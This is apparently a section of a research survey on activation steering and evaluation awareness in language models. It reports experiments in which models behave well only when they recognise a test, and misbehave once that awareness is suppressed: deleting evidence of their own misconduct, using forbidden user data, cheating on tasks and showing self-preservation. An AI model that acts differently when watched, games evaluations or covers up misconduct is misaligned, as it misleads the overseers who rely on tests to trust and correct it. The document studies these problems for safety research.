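Preventative steering and CAFT don't create this incentive, because they train the model only to predict the training text and never reward a low reading. But they can still make the reading misleading. Grant and colleagues found that after preventative steering, the model's activations extended 7 units less along the evil vector than the original model's did, yet its evil score was still about 33. A developer who relied on that vector would have judged the model less evil than the original, even though the original shows hardly any of the trait. Tests of behavior, or a detector not used in training, would be a better check.

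Developers can also train a model using rewards based on the activations of a frozen copy of the original. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to judge whether Gemma-3-12B had properly corrected or withdrawn a doubtful claim. The probes read the frozen copy's activations as it processed text written by the model being trained. That model therefore couldn't raise its reward merely by changing its own activations, though it could still learn to write text that fooled the probes.

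The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. The rest came from detecting doubtful claims while the model was in use and having it correct them, with probes choosing the best of 32 attempts. The result still shows that internal readings can be useful as rewards.

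Some safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique" because it could ruin the tools they need to detect deception. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the warning about straightforward versions in language models but supports research on other designs. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that it would be a mistake not to study the question. Nanda doesn't know whether these methods would do more good than harm in frontier models, but thinks they pose no immediate risk because they are too cumbersome for companies' current training systems.

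## Whether control from the inside avoids alignment problems or adds to them

Before releasing a model, companies test whether it will lie, cheat or sabotage its work when it gets the chance. A model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on work by the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that such evaluation awareness could stop test results from predicting behavior in real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

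A developer can tell the model that the situation is real, but that is weak evidence because anyone writing a test could include the same sentence. Steering doesn't depend on such evidence, since the developer finds a direction in the model's activations for "this is a test", pushes the activations the other way, and sees whether the model behaves worse. This test is probably the strongest practical case for controlling a model from the inside.

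### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes this experiment in detail. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

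They steered against one vector at a time, at every token, while the model worked through "honeypots", invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when the system doesn't log deletions. The table compares three sets of tests.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
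|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all the vectors made the model mention testing much less often, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5 percent, and some did not change it. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so steering at that strength does not by itself cause misconduct. This comparison is less exact for the four vectors made from prompts, because the researchers did not standardize their lengths. In the sabotage scenarios, the increase was one or a few cases out of 50, which could be chance.

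In the deletion scenario, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. With one of the testing vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its text. But the steered model also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas an unsteered model that misbehaves on these tests usually does discuss it. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

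Anthropic also suppressed awareness during longer conversations in which another model tried to draw out bad behavior. In one, Sonnet 4.5 was under pressure to build an accurate content filter and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Without steering, it did not use the data. With "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this broke the rules. The strongest vectors had much larger effects than random features. They mostly made the model follow harmful instructions rather than pursue harmful goals of its own, and none made it behave worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

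Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes when it is being tested. Recognizing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles, so this doesn't necessarily involve deception.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

How often a model mentions being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterward, recognized tests in 45.5 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them without being asked in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites these figures as evidence that a drop in stated awareness may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning it.

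In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that can look for unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text. The other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

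‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

so *V* learns to write descriptions that preserve as much of the activation as possible. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true or even readable. Training both copies on ordinary summaries first keeps it readable, but the descriptions still often include false details about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes, and to claims that recur over several tokens.

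*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* measured Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by describing its activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. A transcript counted as aware if an automatic grader found awareness in even one description. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts met this standard, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and less than 1 percent in real conversations with Claude.

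These rates are hard to interpret because they draw on 50 tokens per transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. In a check on real coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

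They checked the measure by steering the model. Steering toward a testing vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This is weaker support than it seems, because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the tool reads, so the tool may have detected the vector itself. A better check was to rewrite test prompts to look like ordinary requests, which doesn't change activations directly. After the rewriting, measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

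### Results from other models

*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar steering experiment on that model. Suppressing the model's awareness of tests and monitoring made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, suppressing this awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

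Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects". The evidence is less clear for the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card cheema (2026) examined in November in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43 percent of test transcripts, a judge using interpretability tools connected awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made the behavior better or worse.

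Results for open-weight models vary. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking both away from awareness and toward it. The self-preservation rate fell both times, from 33.2 percent to 22.4 percent in one direction and 27.0 percent in the other. If the model had been hiding a tendency toward self-preservation, suppressing awareness should have raised the rate. Because steering in opposite directions had similar effects, the change probably had little to do with awareness, which shows why these experiments need controls.

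### Whether a sentence works as well

To check whether steering reveals how a model behaves outside tests, researchers need a model whose behavior outside tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained one to add type hints, which are labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. According to Donnelly and colleagues' description of the study, steering the model toward "deployment" (real use) made it add type hints less often during evaluations. This is good evidence that the method can work, although a coding habit may be easier to change than a disposition to deceive.

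Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning tests in words. They then compared the effect of steering with that of plain statements in the system prompt. The table shows how often the symbol appeared.

| Dataset | No added statement | Told it is deployed | Steered toward deployment | Told it is not being evaluated |
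|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge questions | 99.7% | 98.3% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 61.0% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real user messages | 14.8% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering worked better than telling the model it was deployed, but much less well than telling it that it was not being evaluated. The two statements may have had different effects because a deployed model can still be tested. These results weaken the claim that an instruction can't remove the model's belief that it is being evaluated. However, the model may have left out the symbol because the prompt stated the answer, and its behavior when tempted may not have changed. A more capable model might also be suspicious of a prompt that says there is no test.

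Statements about testing can also affect how frontier models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark lowered the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results, which come from one task, very tentative. They show that an added sentence can make a model more cautious, but not whether one can remove a suspicion the model already has.

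Developers can also reduce a model's awareness of being tested by changing the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task was plausible, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated it. Developers should make tests more natural before trying steering, because doing so doesn't disturb the model's activations. Steering is most useful for checking whether any remaining awareness affects the results.

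### Emotion concepts

Anthropic's 2026 work found that steering a model along directions for emotion concepts changed how often it misbehaved. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that representations of negative emotion became more active as the model failed repeatedly. In some cases, the model took a shortcut when activity along the "desperate" direction peaked. The evidence in *Overview* is only a correlation, since a hard task could cause both the activity and the shortcut.

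A steering experiment can reveal a cause of misconduct that a written rule would not address. For example, steering might reduce the pressure that leads a model to cheat, while a rule would only forbid the cheating. Such a result wouldn't establish that the model feels anything. Steering toward calm could backfire if the same representation helps the model recognize that something is wrong, so a developer would have to check that the model still reports problems.

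### Control that does not need cooperation

These experiments support the main argument for steering, which is that it works whether or not the model would follow an instruction. The developer also doesn't have to believe anything the model says about itself. When Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test, its reply gave no sign of a hidden reason, but steering provided evidence of one.

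Being able to adjust the strength is useful in these tests too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalyzed tests of Opus 4.6 and found three evaluations on which both spoken and unspoken awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger. A developer can also run the same test with the vector set to zero and attribute the difference to the vector.

But bypassing a model's cooperation doesn't guarantee a result. Some models partly recover from steering, and a vector can affect behavior the developer didn't mean to change. The strength setting measures how far the activation moves, not how much the model's belief changes. Turning off the vector restores the original computation, but not files that an agent has deleted. Steering therefore has a real but narrow advantage. It doesn't require the model's consent or honesty, but the developer still has to find out what the intervention did.

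### Someone still chooses the target

A vector contains whatever distinguishes the examples used to make it. If the shop's graders mark flattering replies as "polite", a politeness vector made from their labels will push the chatbot toward flattery. Steering the model from the inside does not correct this mistake and may make it harder to notice, because nobody can read a vector as they would an instruction to flatter customers.

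The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had a version of this problem. The vector that led to the deleted files contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI talking to a user, but in the honeypots the model received automated messages rather than messages from a user. Other vectors had labels about fantasy, fiction or simulations, which are related to testing but distinct from it. The measured rate of misconduct was 0 or 9 percent, depending on the vector.

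Donnelly and colleagues found a similar mismatch. The vector that steered their model best was about as good as guessing at detecting the § symbol just before the reply, with a median AUROC of 0.485. A developer who chose the vector for its effect and then used it to check whether awareness was gone could easily get the wrong answer. Donnelly and colleagues also tested several other ways of reading activations, but none detected awareness reliably, and the best had a median AUROC of 0.717.

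Steering still depends on someone choosing the right target, but so do prompting and training. A vague instruction can specify the wrong behavior, and training on flattering examples teaches a model to flatter.

Natural language autoencoders could make steering targets more readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for a random odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description of the model's activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering with this vector made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than steering with a random vector did.

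In this method, the developer writes the change in words, so other people can inspect it, but the words don't fully determine what the vector does. In another test, the researchers tried to change the planned rhyme in a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded only about half the time.

### Changing behavior without changing aims

One argument is that steering restrains a misaligned model without aligning it. Suppose a company steers a model away from deception, and the model no longer lies in any test. Its weights haven't changed, so whatever made it lie is still there. The lying may return if the steering fails on some input or someone turns it off.

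The objection is correct about a vector that the software adds during use, but it also applies to system prompts. Training changes the weights, but it too can improve behavior mainly in situations that developers check. During Sonnet 4.5's training, the "Fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on honeypots. Since suppressing that feature increased misconduct, Anthropic thinks this increase probably explains part of the model's better scores. Training had apparently taught the model to recognize suspicious situations, but it also brought some general improvement, because suppressing awareness caused less misconduct in the final model than in an earlier version.

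A language model's "aims" are hard to define apart from how it behaves across situations. In practice, developers need to know whether its good behavior will continue in situations nobody has tested. Steering can help them find out by removing one possible reason for the good behavior, so they can check whether the behavior persists. When developers use steering to produce the good behavior, success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the intervention worked on the inputs they tested.

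A company could steer a released model toward believing that it is always being tested, in the hope that it would behave well. This would exploit the model's tendency to behave differently under testing without fixing it, and might backfire. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks there are no real consequences. A model that treats a real emergency as an exercise could be more dangerous than one that takes it seriously.

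### What a steered test measures

A company wants to know how the unsteered model will behave with real users, but a steered test measures a different computation. Let *w* be the share of cases in which the model recognizes a test, *a* its rate of misconduct in those cases, and *b* its rate in the others. The rate that the company measures is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 8 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the company's tests, the company measures a misbehavior rate of 0.8 percent. In real use, where the model suspects a test only 1 percent of the time, the rate is 7.9 percent. If steering lowers the 90 percent to 10 percent, the company measures 7.2 percent, which is close to the rate in real use.

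The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If steering also impairs the model's judgment and raises misconduct by 4 points, the company measures 11.2 percent and blames the model for damage that the steering caused. If steering only stops the model from mentioning tests while it still recognizes them, the company measures 0.8 percent again and is falsely reassured. Random vectors help with the first error because they show the effect of a general disturbance. They can't rule out that the steering vector combines awareness of tests with ethical behavior. Anthropic can't exclude that explanation for Sonnet 4.5 but considers it less likely, since the prompts and features behind its vectors didn't refer to good or bad conduct.

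Prompts can distort a test as well. Telling a model that nobody is evaluating it may also suggest that nobody is watching, which is a different belief. Rewriting a test to look natural may change how hard or tempting it is. Agreement between several imperfect methods is better evidence than a result from one, especially if the methods are likely to fail for different reasons.

A test can also be useful even when the model is aware of being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* argues that if a test uses the same tasks as real use, anything about them that makes the model suspicious will probably do so in real use too, so the test still represents what users will see. This argument fails for rare, high-stakes situations, which are the hardest to copy from ordinary use. For those, Anthropic says that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be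 enough.

### Control that users cannot see

Steering leaves no trace in the conversation. A user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, follows a hidden instruction or has a vector pushing it away from the subject. The person who runs the model decides what the vector does, and may have interests that conflict with the user's.

This concern became concrete in 2026, when Anthropic announced in Claude Fable 5's system card that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter requests and use steering to avoid helping with the development of frontier models, without telling the user. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic could legitimately refuse this help, but that doing so secretly was a serious mistake. After strong protests, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours. Fable 5 now visibly switches to a weaker model, Opus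 4.8, when its filters detect such a request.

Under the original plan, a researcher could have received a subtly worse answer and relied on it, whereas a visible refusal would have let them look elsewhere. A hidden system prompt, or training a model to give poor answers on chosen subjects, could secretly cause the same harm. Steering adds the ability to apply such a change to selected requests without leaving any text that could later leak.

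Disclosure would answer much of the objection. A company could publish what it steers, in which situations and at what strength, and let outside evaluators test the model with the vector on and off. Users would still have to trust that the published settings were the ones in use, much as they do with published system prompts.

### Consent and trust

Some people object to steering out of concern for the model. In the comments on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, one reader compares steering a model without its consent to drugging a person, and recalls that Golden Gate Claude often tried to talk about something other than the bridge. Another replies that a steering vector might implant a specific false belief, which drugs don't do. A third comment argues that if safety depends on steering, people should steer now and make amends later if they decide the models were harmed.

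The moral objection depends on whether models have interests, which nobody has settled. Golden Gate Claude's attempts to change the subject aren't proof that they do, because the user's question combined with the steering could produce the same text. The first commenter also makes the practical argument that good relations between a model and its developer may help during alignment training. A model that learns its developers manipulate its beliefs might have less reason to accept their assurances. Invented test scenarios create the same problem without steering. But a company that refuses to use such tests may release a model whose faults harm people. A reasonable compromise would be to tell models in general that such tests happen, keep the interventions limited, and use them only when gentler methods can't answer the question.

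### How much developers rely on steering now

In its published work, Anthropic uses steering mainly to examine models before release. It repeated the Sonnet 4.5 experiments on evaluation awareness with later models, and it has recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes the Sonnet 4.5 work as one of the cases that influenced his team's shift toward problems with practical value.

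Outside researchers often can't repeat these tests. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of test awareness in its sample, 42.6 percent, and a low rate of self-preservation, 12.7 percent. Without access to the activations, the study couldn't establish whether the model behaved well in general or only when it recognized a test. Steering a closed model therefore adds to public evidence only if the company publishes the results or gives evaluators access.

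Even with that access, Anthropic does not treat the problem as solved. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to add checks for unspoken awareness to future pre-release audits, using natural language autoencoders. These checks read a model's activations without changing them. The researchers still use steering, along with tracing SAE features and inspecting the training data, to confirm what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest.
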